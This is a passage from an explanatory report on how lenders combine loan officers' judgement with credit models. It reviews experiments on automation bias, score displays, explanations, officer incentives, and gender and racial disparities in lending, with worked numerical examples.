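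The measure has a weakness because it compares two different kinds of model. The model that used the text was a more elaborate neural network than those that used only the recorded facts, so some of the difference may come from the network rather than the text. When Cong and colleagues gave the text to a conventional machine-learning model, the AUC was 0.745, only 0.004 above the best result without text. They also say that retraining helped the recovery because the lender relied more on hard information. If so, the formula counted better use of hard information as soft information.

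The experiment is also a simulation, since Prosper borrowers in 2008 did not have ChatGPT. The rewriting changed the presentation more than the facts, whereas actual borrowers might add details that help a lender, or invent them. Prosper no longer uses borrowers' narratives.

ChatGPT improved the AUC in Wu's study and reduced it in Cong's, but the tasks were different. Wu and colleagues asked it to look for reasons the borrower might default, using a report by an officer who had no obvious reason to flatter the borrower. Cong and colleagues asked it to make the borrower sound trustworthy. A lender can expect ChatGPT to improve the AUC when the lender controls both the source and the instructions, and to reduce it when the borrower controls them. Officers who use ChatGPT to make their own memos more persuasive could cause the same loss of information inside the bank.

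### Forged statements and a real shop

A dishonest borrower can alter the hard information as well. In Auto Finance News, Informed, a company that checks documents for car lenders, says that applicants with fabricated papers easily pass an interview and that some use AI tools to alter their bank statements. It says its software finds templates reused at several dealers and inconsistencies in files that a person could not detect. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but an officer who meets a charming applicant is unlikely to notice an edited PDF. A lender can avoid many of these forgeries by getting the transactions directly from the bank, though an owner can still move money between accounts to make sales look higher.

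By visiting, a loan officer can check whether the shop exists, has stock on its shelves and has customers. An owner can borrow stock for the day, but that takes more effort than editing a file, and neighbours may tell the officer if the shop has been closed for months.

Forgery is a particular problem for a lender that uses routing. In the earlier example, the lender approved a 20,000-dollar loan without a visit if the estimated default probability was below 8.3 percent, so a forger will try to look at least that safe. If a fraudulent borrower repays nothing and a 150-dollar visit always exposes the fraud, visiting every apparently safe applicant saves money when more than 0.75 percent of them are fraudulent, or more than 3 percent for a 5,000-dollar loan. The lender can estimate its fraud rate by visiting a random sample of these applicants. The visitor only has to confirm that the business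 is real, so the lender could send someone who has no say in the loan and no bonus that depends on it.

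## How officers use the machine's advice

An officer who has visited a grocer may know facts missing from the model's data, such as nearby roadworks, a debt to a cousin or a son's promise to help. This knowledge earns the lender money only if the officer overrides the model when those facts should change the decision and follows it otherwise. Researchers have tested how well professional lenders do this, but most participants saw only the applicant's file.

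### Too much weight or too little

An officer can accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, which is automation bias, or discount it too heavily, which is algorithm aversion. Dreyfuss and Hoong express the weight that the officer gives to the machine's evidence as a single number, *α*. In a simplified form, for an officer whose own information is independent of the machine's, the formula is

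odds of repayment = officer's own odds × λᵅ

Here λ is the rate at which the machine's score occurs among borrowers who repay, divided by the rate at which it occurs among those who default. An officer who weighs the score correctly has an *α* of 1. A higher *α* means the officer gives the score too much weight, which is automation bias, and a lower one means the officer gives it too little.

The grocer's lender breaks even at a default probability of 14.3 percent, or odds of 6 to 1 in favour of repayment. Suppose an officer puts the odds at 4 to 1 and then sees a good score, with a λ of 2. The correct odds are now 8 to 1, so the officer should approve. With an *α* of 0.5, the officer instead arrives at 5.7 to 1 and refuses. A second officer, who knows the shop well, starts at 20 to 1 and sees a poor score, with a λ of 0.5. The correct odds are now 10 to 1, so this officer should also approve,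 but with an *α* of 2 the officer arrives at 5 to 1 and refuses.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which doctors, judges and supply-chain workers discounted a machine's advice. People forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. They also trust machines less when a task seems subjective or the stakes are high, and some experts see the advice as a threat to their authority.

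Automation bias has a different cause. People have less reason to make an effort as the machine improves, as in the model by Athey and colleagues. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* on 181 professional recruiters, each with 44 résumés to review. According to Yang and colleagues' account of the study, recruiters who trusted a high-performing AI too much did a poorer job of screening.

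A lender cannot easily tell from its override records alone why an officer refused a loan that the model recommended. The officer may dislike taking advice from machines, may have double-counted information the model had already used, such as the borrower's spring deposits, or may know something relevant that was not in the model's data.

### Five ways to show one score

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested different displays on 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors, who had 12 years of experience on average. In October and November 2024, each participant judged 60 real applications for personal loans and mortgages from Home Credit, a multinational lender. They saw the size of the loan and its instalments, the applicant's age, income and time in the current job, and three credit scores. They earned ten cents each time they approved someone who had repaid on time or refused someone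 who had not.

After ten practice decisions, the specialists made ten decisions with each of five displays, in random order. One display showed only the application. Another added an AI's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the applicant would repay. Each of the other three replaced that number with a yes or no, depending on whether it was above a cutoff of 30, 50 or 70. The AI was trained on the records of 300,000 applicants, and it used every fact the specialists could see.

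| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and full score | 69.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

On their own, the specialists barely did better than approving everyone, which would have been correct 66 percent of the time. The full score added two points, which could easily be due to chance. With the yes-or-no signal at 50, the specialists were six points more accurate than with no AI and four points more accurate than with the full score. When Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for which applications each person saw, the advantage over the full score shrank to 2.9 points but remained statistically significant. The specialists also decided about three seconds faster with that signal than with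 the full score, out of roughly 45 seconds per application.

The AI alone would have been right 82 percent of the time. Even with the best display, the specialists were right about eight fewer times in every hundred, because their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected. They had no extra information about the borrower. Once the AI's score was known, a specialist's opinion did not improve the prediction of repayment, so the best policy was never to override. The experiment did not test officers who had visited the borrower's business, but for a lender whose officers work only from the file, it supports automating the decision more strongly than redesigning the display.

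The mistakes came from what the specialists believed about the applicants. Most specialists approved applicants they thought had more than a 50 percent chance of repaying and refused those they thought had less, as the bonus rewarded. But in estimating that chance, they gave too much weight to their own reading of the file. Men and women did equally well without the AI, but men gained nearly four times as much from it because they were more willing to rely on it. Specialists with less experience did worse without the AI and gained more from it.

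Officers may choose badly if a lender lets them pick their own display. At the end of the study, 69 of the 149 specialists asked for the full score, 45 for a yes-or-no signal and 35 for no AI at all. Half of those who had earned most with a yes-or-no signal chose the full score. Many specialists also wanted the cutoff for a yes to be higher than 50. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that training had taught the specialists to pick out clearly good applicants.

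### Why less information helped

A yes-or-no recommendation contains less information than a score, so a person who used either perfectly would do at least as well with the score. The recommendation can help someone who uses the score badly, because it groups close cases with clear ones.

Suppose that half of all applicants repay, that correctly approving an applicant is worth as much as correctly rejecting one, and that the AI's score already reflects everything in the file. The officer still treats the score and the file as separate evidence. Suppose also that 80 percent of applicants who score above 50 repay, so a "yes" (a score above 50) means the odds of repayment are 4 to 1. The table follows two applicants whom the lender should approve.

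| AI's score | Officer's own odds of repayment | Officer's estimate with the full score | Officer's estimate with "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 to 2 | 43%, refuses | 67%, approves |
| 95 | 1 to 6 | 76%, approves | 40%, refuses |

The officer's mild doubt about the first applicant outweighs a score of 60 but not a "yes", which carries as much weight as the average good score. The change hurts the second applicant, because "yes" understates a score of 95. The lender gains overall if cases like the first are more common, as they should be when the officer and the AI use the same file and their assessments rarely differ sharply.

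The choice of threshold matters as much as the simplicity of the signal. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the best threshold is usually close to the point where someone relying on the AI alone would switch from refusing to approving. A threshold of 70 percent labels an applicant with a 60 percent chance of repaying as a "no", and a threshold of 30 percent labels one with a 40 percent chance as a "yes". The proof assumes that a small shift in the threshold would barely change who follows the signal, and that the people who follow it resemble those who do not.

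In the experiment, the signal changed at 50 percent because both kinds of error cost the same. The grocer's lender loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so its signal should change at an 85.7 percent chance of repayment. If it used the 50 percent threshold, it would signal "yes" for applicants with a 40 percent chance of default. The threshold would also have to change with the loan's margin, collateral and handling cost.

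An officer who knows the borrower needs the model's estimate of the probability of default, not just a yes or no. Suppose a visit leaves the officer with a mild doubt, which happens with 60 percent of borrowers who default and 40 percent of those who repay. The doubt would raise an estimate of 9 percent to 12.9 percent, and the loan would still be worth making, but it would raise an estimate of 12 percent to 17 percent, and the lender should refuse. An officer who knows only that the model recommended approval cannot tell these two cases apart.

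Sorting applications into bands is a possible compromise. The underwriting systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy American mortgages from lenders, already use categories such as "approve", "refer" and "ineligible". Dreyfuss and Hoong also describe a proposal by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) to give a recommendation for applications at the two extremes and show only the score for those in the middle. That suits an officer who visits borrowers, since the middle applications are the ones where a visit can change the decision.

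Results from other tasks are mixed. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, simplifying the AI's predictions worked no better than showing them in full. Those participants were members of the public, and checking a claim differs from judging a loan. Dreyfuss and Hoong also use a model of how the specialists decide to predict the effect of choosing a display for each specialist from that person's past decisions. They estimate that this would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points, and that about 45 percent of the specialists would need a threshold other than 50.

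### Bankers with the final say

Yang and colleagues found that human judgement did less harm at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans and wanted to advise them on which to fund. In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each judged ten loans from a set of 24, some of which had defaulted. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's risk estimate, given as one of seven categories, and decided again. The bankers and the AI had the same seven facts about each loan, including the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation. Each banker could earn ten euros for a correct first recommendation and ten more for a correct final one, on loans picked at random.

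Seeing the AI's estimate moved the bankers closer to it, but their final recommendation still differed from the AI's 30 percent of the time. Their accuracy was three percentage points lower than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few bankers, the result is consistent with anything from an eight-point loss in accuracy to a two-point gain, approximately, so it does not show that giving them the final say was harmless.

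When a banker and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no recommendation, one of them must be right. If they disagree in 30 cases out of a hundred and the bankers end up three points behind, the bankers were right in roughly 13 or 14 of those cases and the AI in 16 or 17. The bankers' overrides were therefore right about half the time. They did less harm than the American specialists' overrides, perhaps because the AI was weaker, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.79 for the one that Dreyfuss and Hoong used.

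The bankers' involvement had a clearer effect on the customers. In a second stage, customers followed advice more closely when told that a banker had worked with the AI than when told it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier loans. Yet both versions were right on seven of the ten loans that customers considered. The effect was just as strong when the bank presented the same advice as a banker's and didn't mention the AI. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust. Borrowers may likewise accept a lender's decision more readily because an officer signed it, whether or not the officer improved it.

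### When officers can see the reasons

The specialists and the bankers saw the model's result but not the reasons for it. An officer who can see which facts led to the result is more likely to notice when the model is wrong about the case.

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information the human evaluators received, whether they worked with the machine, and whether its output came with an explanation. Neither extensive information nor explanations alone helped evaluators improve on the machine. When evaluators had both, the default rate was significantly lower than under the machine's decisions alone.

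Lu and Zhang trace the improvement to what they call active rethinking. An explanation drew the evaluators' attention to a fact, which they then connected with overlooked facts that could correct the machine's mistake. For example, an explanation might show that the model marked the grocer down for a fall in deposits. An evaluator who also has the supplier invoices can check the explanation against them and see that purchases held steady, which suggests that customers had started paying in cash. Without the explanation, the evaluator might never think to compare the invoices with the deposits.

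Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, report a field experiment with four conditions: limited or rich information, each with or without the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the improvement varied by condition. Evaluators who simply judged loans differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more often, but those disagreements added no value. Useful disagreements began when an evaluator noticed that the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other. For instance, a model might treat a grocer's rising sales as a good sign and its larger payments to wholesalers as a bad one, even though a shop that sells more has to buy more.

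Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a small number of cases, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons did not make them disagree much more often, but it made their overrides more selective. These overrides reduced wrong rejections without significantly increasing bad approvals.

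The two experiments may not be independent. Lu and Zhang worked on both papers, both acknowledge the same research grant, and both vary the amount of information and the presence of reasons. Wang and colleagues cite *1 + 1 > 2?* as a separate paper, but the two may still share a lender or a set of decisions. Until that is clear, they count as one body of evidence, not as a finding confirmed by a second team. However, *1 + 1 > 2?* found that people improved on the machine in only one combination of conditions, while Wang and colleagues report a more general benefit from working together.

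Explanations can also lead to worse decisions. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people shifted their judgments too far towards an AI's predictions and performed worse, especially when the predictions came with explanations. A plausible explanation gives an officer another reason to agree, and an officer with little other information cannot find any flaw in it. That would fit Lu and Zhang's result for explanations alone.

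From their results, Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and using people to correct its errors where the applicant's features form no clear pattern. This complicates the case for sending officers the applications closest to the break-even point. Sending them close cases suits officers who visit the applicant, because a new fact from a visit is most likely to change the decision when the case is close. Lu and Zhang's approach suits officers who only reread the file. They can help mainly by finding something the model misread, which could happen at any level of estimated risk.

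If contradictions in the machine's reasons prompt good overrides, a lender could also have software look for them. A program can easily flag an explanation that treats sales and purchases as opposite signs. Officers would then spend less time searching and would still decide whether the contradiction matters.

### Advice, or a decision that stands

A lender can present the same kind of model as advice for the officer to consult or as a decision that takes effect unless the officer changes it. In *Does FinTech Reduce Human Biases?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues studied a Chinese company that tried both approaches for loans secured by cars. The company first gave officers a credit score based on big data, and later let an algorithm decide unless an officer overrode it.

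*Does FinTech reduce human biases?* measures bias as the gap between the share of a car's value that officers lent to local borrowers and the share they lent to borrowers from elsewhere. The score had no effect on this gap when officers only consulted it. When the algorithm made the decision, the gap narrowed substantially, and the difference in default rates between the two groups did not widen. The 2025 version of the paper reports that officers adjusted the algorithm's decisions only modestly.

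The comparison covers one lender at two different times, and the later algorithm may have been better than the earlier score. Still, officers can ignore a score without doing anything, but they have to act to change a decision the algorithm has already made. This extra step probably discourages overrides based on habit or vague preference. It may equally discourage an officer who has a good reason to override but many applications waiting, so modest adjustments could mean either that the officers agreed with the algorithm or that they had stopped checking its decisions.

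Better evidence may come from *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025), a registered trial planned to cover 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications. Half the officers work without AI. The other half can consult one of two versions of an assistant that the researchers built by training general-purpose AI models on the bank's past loans. The researchers record the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the final decision, so they can see whether the officer or the AI was right when they disagreed. The bank was to provide the assistant from September 2025 to September 2026, and the trial runs until September 2027. The registration lists no results.

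The trial will be better at showing how officers respond to the advice than at measuring defaults. Each version of the assistant would cover about 1,250 applications, and the bank will refuse some of them. Even if it approved them all and 5 percent defaulted, a change of less than about two percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans, so the trial will not show how refused applicants would have repaid.

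### What officers are paid for

Dreyfuss and Hoong paid people for correct decisions, as did Yang and colleagues. Many lenders instead pay officers for loan volume, which gives them a reason to ignore bad news from any source, including a visit to the borrower. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, summarise an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) with loan officers at a commercial bank in India. When the officers earned more for making more loans, they approved more applications and the quality of the loans fell.

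Agarwal and Ben-David studied the same kind of incentive in the small-business unit of one of the largest American banks. Its officers in New England interviewed applicants at length, gave each one a risk rating and decided together with the branch manager. Until 2005 they received a fixed salary. The bank then cut the salary of about half of them by 20 percent and added a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the dollar amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of the decision.

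The bank gave the bonus to officers whose personnel records were on one of two computer systems left over from a merger, rather than choosing officers at random. The two groups' applications and loans had looked alike the year before. The study covers more than 30,000 applications and 130 officers over two years. Officers with the bonus made 31 percent more loans than those on a fixed salary, and their loans were 15 percent larger. The default rate rose by 24 percent.

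The bank had hoped that officers would find new customers, but Agarwal and Ben-David detected no increase in applications. The additional loans came from approving a larger share of applicants. These borrowers looked as good on paper as earlier ones, with similar credit scores, risk ratings and interest rates. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers approved applicants whose records looked good and overlooked unfavourable soft information. The bonus would have given an officer a reason to ignore information like the debt to the cousin.

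As a safeguard, the bank withheld an officer's bonus if a later review found unsatisfactory underwriting in more than 5 percent of that officer's approvals. This did not prevent the rise in defaults, probably because reviewers saw the loan files, which looked better than the loans themselves.

The bonus also made statistical predictions of default less reliable. Credit scores still predicted default on loans made by officers on a fixed salary, but not on loans made by officers with a bonus. A fuller model that Agarwal and Ben-David estimated failed in the same way, mainly for loans larger than those it was trained on. A model trained on past loans depends partly on what officers screened out before anyone recorded it. If officers stop screening, the same bank balance and credit score no longer indicate the same risk, so a lender that changes how it pays its officers has to test its model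 again.

Removing the officer's power to override would not solve the problem if the officer still enters the data, such as estimates of the grocer's cash sales, stock value and household expenses. If the application fails with monthly sales of 9,000 dollars, an officer who earns a bonus for loan volume can try 9,500. The score then looks like hard information but partly reflects the officer's wish to make the loan. The American car lender's underwriters did something similar when they kept loans just below the 125 percent line. A lender can limit this by taking figures directly from the bank account, keeping every version of an application, and checking whether loans that passed on a second or third attempt default more often.

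### Setting the terms for an override

An officer should record a judgement before seeing the model's score. Dreyfuss and Hoong found no systematic difference in decisions when the AI's score came before the application, but they used that order for only a tenth of the cases, about 600 decisions, so they could have missed a difference of a few points. The better reason for recording a judgement first is that the lender can compare it with one made after the officer sees the score, as in the German experiment. The lender can then see whether the officer had useful knowledge, whether the model changed the officer's mind, and which of the two was right about the loans the lender made.

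The officer still needs some of the model's output before a visit. Liu found that alarming figures led officers to make more calls and learn more, so an officer visiting a grocer whose deposits fell in the spring should know about the drop beforehand. The lender can give the officer a question to ask about the drop and withhold the score until the officer has written down an answer.

The display should depend on what the officer can add. An officer who works only from the file will probably do best with a yes or no, with the cutoff at the lender's break-even point, if the lender keeps an officer in that role. An officer who has met the borrower needs the score or a few bands, plus the main reasons and the records to check them against. Lu and Zhang's results give little support for adding explanations to a screen that shows nothing else.

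An officer who overrides the model should write down the fact behind the decision and whether it was already in the model's data. An officer who cites falling deposits may be counting them twice, because they are already in the bank data. A note that the council closed the street until June adds new information, which a colleague can verify. But if only overrides require a written reason, a tired officer can save ten minutes by agreeing with the model. The lender can reduce that temptation by also asking for a reason in a random sample of agreements.

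Pay has to reflect the cost of each error. Suppose an officer earns *b* for each loan approved and loses *d* if it defaults. The officer gains on average from approving a loan whenever its default probability *p* is below *b*/*d*. To match the grocer's break-even point of 14.3 percent, *d* must be seven times *b*. With a bonus of 20 dollars and a deduction of 60, the officer would gain by approving anyone with a default probability below 33 percent. With the same bonus and a deduction of 140 dollars, an officer who made 100 loans, eight of which defaulted, would keep 880 dollars of a 2,000-dollar bonus. The lender would have to withhold the money until most of the loans had been repaid or had defaulted. It would also need to keep workloads low enough for officers to judge each case carefully.

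The deduction for a default should be the same whether or not the officer followed the model. Suppose the model estimates the grocer's risk of default at 17 percent, and the officer, who knows about the roadworks, correctly estimates it at 11. With 20 dollars for each approved loan and a 140-dollar deduction for a default, the officer expects to gain 4.60 dollars by approving the loan. If the deduction is 200 dollars when the officer has overridden the model, the officer expects to lose 2 dollars and refuses the loan, and the lender never learns that it turned away a good customer. An informal penalty, such as having to explain the default to a manager, could have the same effect.

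A lender should also be slow to judge individual officers by their overrides. Suppose 11 percent of the loans one officer approves after overriding the machine's refusal end in default, compared with 17 percent for another officer. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 280 such loans to tell the two officers apart, or more than four and a half years at five a month. The lender can learn sooner by pooling all its officers' overrides and sorting them by the written reason. If 40 officers each cite a temporary drop in sales once a month, the lender will have 280 cases in seven months.

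## Which businesses gain or lose credit

A lender that records the reason for each override can learn which overrides make money. It also needs to know who gets the loans, because an officer's discretion helps some borrowers and shuts out others. In Zhejiang, officers had the final say, and the AI would have refused most of the borrowers they approved. At the British lender that Dobbie and colleagues studied, human examiners held immigrant and older applicants to a higher standard.

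Supporters of loan officers and supporters of automation each argue that their approach protects borrowers from the other's failings, and both can be right about different businesses.

### The same file under two names

Jung (2025), in *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, tested whether 720 microfinance officers from 29 Egyptian institutions favoured men. The officers judged printed files from past loan applications, in which Jung had replaced the applicants' names with invented ones. One officer might read about a shop belonging to Noha Mahmoud, and another about the same shop belonging to Ahmed Mahmoud, so that only the applicant's gender differed.

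The 50 files came from one lender, which had approved them all. Thirty of the borrowers had repaid and 20 had fallen at least 90 days behind. Jung left out applicants with very high or very low credit scores because officers have more discretion over the rest. Jung also chose trades in which both men and women often borrow, such as groceries, clothing and poultry, and told the officers that about 60 percent of the borrowers had repaid, with men and women repaying at the same rate.

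Each officer judged ten files. Officers earned 10 Egyptian pounds for approving a borrower who had repaid and lost 10 for refusing one. They earned 15 for refusing a borrower who had defaulted and lost 15 for approving one. Approval therefore paid better than refusal only when the chance of repayment was above 60 percent, so officers who favoured a weak applicant could expect to lose money.

The table covers the 180 officers who worked on these ordinary terms. The gaps in italics could easily be due to chance.

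| Files | Approved under a female name | Extra approvals under a male name |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.8% | 4.4 points |
| Borrower later defaulted | 66.1% | 9.7 points |
| Borrower later repaid | 73.9% | *0.9 points* |
| Late payments on the previous loan | 51.5% | 11.1 points |
| No record of late payments | 76.2% | *2.6 points* |
| Credit score of 700 or below | 57.6% | 9.7 points |
| Credit score above 700 | 77.8% | *0.6 points* |
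| No credit score | 76.0% | *3.5 points* |

Overall, a male name made approval 6.2 percent more likely. Jung describes the bias as generosity towards men, because it appeared mostly in weak applications. Men and women with equally sound businesses did about as well as each other, but men with late payments on their records often got loans that women with the same records did not. Male and female officers showed much the same bias.

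The evidence that officers favoured men is stronger than the evidence that they did so only in weak files. Among borrowers who later repaid, a gap of about five points is consistent with the data. When Jung graded the files with a machine-learning model instead of by repayment, the gap was 6.8 points for weak files and 3.1 for strong ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

Doubling the bonuses and penalties for another 180 officers reduced the gap by 6.6 points, enough to close it. These officers spent about seven seconds longer on each file than the 66 seconds spent under the usual bonuses and penalties. Their accuracy rose by 3.6 points on male-named files but did not improve on female-named ones, so they mainly became stricter with men. Jung also told officers how strongly they associated men with careers and women with family, as measured by a standard test of unconscious bias.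 This reduced the gap by 3.9 points, which could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to establish that doubling the bonuses and penalties works better.

Jung estimates that generosity towards men costs Egyptian banks 3.6 billion pounds (about 73 million dollars) a year. This is only a rough guess, because it applies a bias measured on one microfinance lender's files to the bad loans of the whole banking system. Without the favouritism, the lender would make fewer weak loans to men, but women would get more credit only if it lent them some of the money it saved.

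### When officers could question the chatbot

In a second round, the same officers each judged ten new files. Some worked without AI, some read a chatbot's recommendation and two reasons for it, and some could also ask the chatbot questions.

Jung set the recommendations in advance, so they were the same whichever name was on the file. In each set of ten, the chatbot recommended approving the six borrowers who had repaid and refusing two of the four who had defaulted, but it wrongly recommended approving the other two. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote the reasons and answered the questions. When Jung asked GPT-4o to make its own predictions, it was right on only 48 percent of the 50 files. A conventional machine-learning model that Jung trained on 561 of the lender's loans was right 83 percent of the time, so the preset accuracy of 80 percent was plausible for a good scoring model.

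| Who decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Officers without AI | 55.3% |
| Officers who read the recommendation and reasons | 64.2% |
| Officers who could also ask questions | 61.9% |
| The preset recommendations alone | 80.0% |

Officers without AI made the correct decision less than 60 percent of the time, which is how often approving everyone would have been correct. AI advice, with or without the option to ask questions, improved officers' decisions by an average of 7.8 points. Officers who could ask questions took 45 percent longer, with no further improvement. They were slightly less accurate than those who only read the advice, though the difference could be due to chance.

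When the chatbot wrongly recommended approval, officers who could only read its advice followed it about equally often for applicants with male and female names. Officers who could also ask it questions were about 6 points less likely than the read-only group to accept a mistaken approval for a woman and 5 points more likely to accept one for a man, a combined shift of 11.3 points in favour of men. They also questioned the chatbot more often and disagreed with it more strongly when one of these files had a woman's name. When the chatbot's advice was correct, the name made no clear difference.

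So the conversation made officers more critical of women's weak applications, where criticism was justified, but not of men's. The shift was largest among officers with a college education (19.9 points) and those who had used AI before (23.9 points). College-educated officers had shown little bias in the first round. Jung suggests that a plausible reason from the AI made them more willing to act on a preference they would otherwise have held back. But Jung split the officers by five characteristics, so some large differences could appear by chance.

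Officers asked about only 2.3 of their ten files on average, and 93 percent of the exchanges consisted of one question. Longer exchanges might have exposed weaknesses in the men's files too, or given officers more material to justify what they already wanted to do.

A lender that tested only the chatbot for bias would have found none, because its recommendations did not depend on the name. To find the bias, the lender would have to test the officers' final decisions, for example by occasionally giving two officers the same file under different names. Applying the preset recommendations without an officer would have removed the gap, but only because Jung had made them neutral.

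### How a model learns from biased approvals

A lender's own model learns from past loans, and how biased approvals affect it depends on what the lender trains it to predict. A model trained to imitate officers like those in Jung's first round will learn to recommend loans more often for men with late payments than for women with late payments.

Training the model to predict repayment can produce the opposite bias. In the first round, officers approved 66.1 percent of the defaulters' files under female names and 75.8 percent under male names. The default rate on approved loans would therefore have been about 37 percent for women and 40 percent for men, even though the files were identical. A model trained only on those loans, with the borrower's gender as an input, would rate men as riskier. It would then underrate sound male applicants because officers had approved too many weak ones.

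Leaving gender out of the data may not prevent either bias, because the model may infer gender from the owner's trade or other recorded facts. The better remedy for the distorted default rates is to approve a small number of applicants at random, as Monedo did.

A model can also deny credit to sound businesses because it has too little data about them, even if no biased officer made the past decisions it was trained on. Suppose that half of first-time borrowers have an 8 percent chance of default and the other half have a 24 percent chance. At the grocer's break-even point of 14.3 percent, the lender should approve the safer half. If the records don't distinguish the two halves, the model assigns everyone the average of 16 percent and rejects them all. That estimate is correct for the group as a whole, but the safer half are refused loans that would have been profitable for the lender.

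A visit from a loan officer or better data, such as results from the psychometric test in Peru, could show which of these borrowers are safer.

### Faster processing for Black-owned firms

Automation can change who gets credit even when it isn't used to assess borrowers' risk. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied the Paycheck Protection Program, which supplied about $800 billion in loans to American businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each loan was a fixed multiple of the firm's payroll, and the interest rate was the same for everyone. The government guaranteed the loans in full, so lenders had no reason to turn away a firm because it might default. But many lenders received far more applications than they could handle and had to choose whom to serve first.

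Howell and colleagues used names and locations to infer the race of the business owners behind 4.2 million loans. Fintech lenders, which process loans online with little manual work, made 17.4 percent of these loans but 53.6 percent of those to Black-owned firms. Black-owned firms received 26.5 percent of the fintech lenders' loans, compared with 6.2 percent of the four largest banks' loans and 3.3 percent of small banks' loans.

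The cost of handling an application explains part of the difference. Lenders earned a 5 percent fee on loans of up to $350,000. The typical fintech loan was about $15,300 and earned the lender $767, while a $100,000 loan earned $5,000 for much the same paperwork. Banks that processed applications by hand therefore had good reason to handle the large loans first. Black-owned firms tended to need small loans and were more likely to be in areas with few bank branches. Before any adjustment, they were 40 percentage points more likely than other firms to borrow from a fintech lender. The gap fell to 12.1 points when Howell and colleagues compared firms of the same kind with similar loans in the same places.

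Fintech lenders differ from banks in many ways besides automation, so the more persuasive evidence comes from small banks that automated during the programme by handing their loan processing to a software company. Black-owned firms received 4.4 percent of these banks' loans before the change, and that share then rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate. The increase was 4.3 points after adjusting for loan size and the firm's type and location, so serving smaller firms in new places explains only part of it.

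Howell and colleagues argue that automation also left less room for discrimination. They tested this with about 280,000 applications to Lendio, an online marketplace that passed each application to a bank or a fintech lender almost at random. Fintech lenders treated Black-owned firms and others alike. At conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points (12.3 percent) less likely to get a loan than similar firms with other owners. They were also 5.8 points more likely to end up with no loan from any lender, so many of the refused firms did not find another lender.

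The pattern was stronger in places with more hostility towards Black people, which Howell and colleagues measured with six indicators, including racist internet searches and housing segregation. Differences in firms' revenue or fraud rates did not explain the pattern. One of the researchers works for Ocrolus, which processes financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data, but the findings on banks that automated do not rely on Ocrolus's bank-statement data.

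The guarantee makes the discrimination easier to detect, but it also limits how far the findings apply to ordinary lending. The software checked payrolls and documents but did not predict who would default. A lender that bears the risk also has to make that prediction, and its model may make the errors described above. The findings apply most directly to tasks before the lending decision. If software prepares the grocer's file and puts it in the queue, an officer has less chance to leave it at the bottom of the pile, even if the officer still makes the decision.

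### Which businesses grow with a larger loan

A loan does not always benefit the business that receives it. In *Big Loans to Small Businesses*, Bryan, Karlan and Osman (2023) worked with the Alexandria Business Association, a large Egyptian microfinance lender that wanted to make larger loans. The lender usually limited a new loan to one and a half times the client's previous one. For the study, it picked existing clients it thought might benefit, then offered a randomly chosen group loans four times as large as their previous ones and the others loans twice as large.

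On average, the larger loans had little effect on profits. But an average near zero can hide large gains and losses, so Bryan and colleagues estimated the effect for owners with different traits, *x*:

effect(*x*) = expected profit with the larger loan − expected profit with the smaller loan

Nobody can observe the same business's profit under both offers. But because the lender assigned the offers at random, the researchers could compare similar owners who received different offers. They used machine learning to predict how the choice of offer would affect each owner's profit, then sorted the businesses into four equal groups by predicted effect.

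| | Quarter with the highest predicted effect | Quarter with the lowest predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change in profit from the larger loan | +55% | −52% |
| Rise in the chance of default that officers expected | nearly 45% | 25% |

The estimates are imprecise, with plausible gains of 14 to 96 percent in the top group and plausible losses of 7 to 97 percent in the bottom group. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Larger Loans on Micro-Enterprise Profits in Egypt* adds that larger loans made businesses in the bottom group less likely to survive.

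Loan officers would probably have given the larger loans to the wrong owners. They thought the top group was more likely to default, though Bryan and colleagues found no evidence that it was. They also expected these owners to increase their revenue more, but had little reason to act on that expectation. Most of an officer's pay was a bonus, which the officer lost if less than 97 percent of their loans were repaid on schedule. After the study, the lender began to base the bonus on the profitability of each officer's loans.

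Past success would also have been a misleading guide. Among owners who received the smaller loans, those in the bottom group earned higher profits than those in the top group. Bryan and colleagues suggest that many owners in the bottom group were too optimistic, which can lead an owner to take worthwhile risks with a small loan but unwise ones with a large loan. Owners in this group were more likely to agree with statements such as "I tend to act first and worry about consequences later", which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

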